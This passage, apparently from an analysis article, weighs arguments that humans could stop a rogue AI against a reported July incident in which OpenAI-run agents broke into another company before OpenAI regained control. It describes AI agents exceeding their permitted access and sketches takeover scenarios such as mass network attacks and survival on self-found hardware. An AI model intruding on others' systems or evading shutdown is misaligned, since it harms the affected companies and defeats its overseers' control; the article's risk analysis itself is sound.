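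The Hugging Face incident doesn't contradict that judgement, because OpenAI regained control within days of the July alert. But the judgement came before any model had finished even the institute's easier network, and OpenAI now says that today's models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible.

The assumption that people would notice a rogue AI early has weakened most. The agents were running on OpenAI's own computers and its staff saw warning signs, but the agents still broke into another company. Humanity's numbers also look less useful in a fight over computer networks, because hundreds of agents can join an attack within hours.

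People's ability to switch an AI off has proved more reliable, at least while the AI runs on its owner's machines. The agents ran some commands on other companies' machines, but the models controlling them ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. No test has yet shown a rogue AI surviving for long on hardware it had to find for itself.

The claim about weapons has changed little. Soldiers still operate most of them, though commanders increasingly rely on AI for information. The claim that AI needs human labour is also still strong, because robots can pack car parts but are far from able to run mines and chip factories. Neither the hacking tests nor the July incident gives any reason to think current AI could hunt down people scattered across the world.
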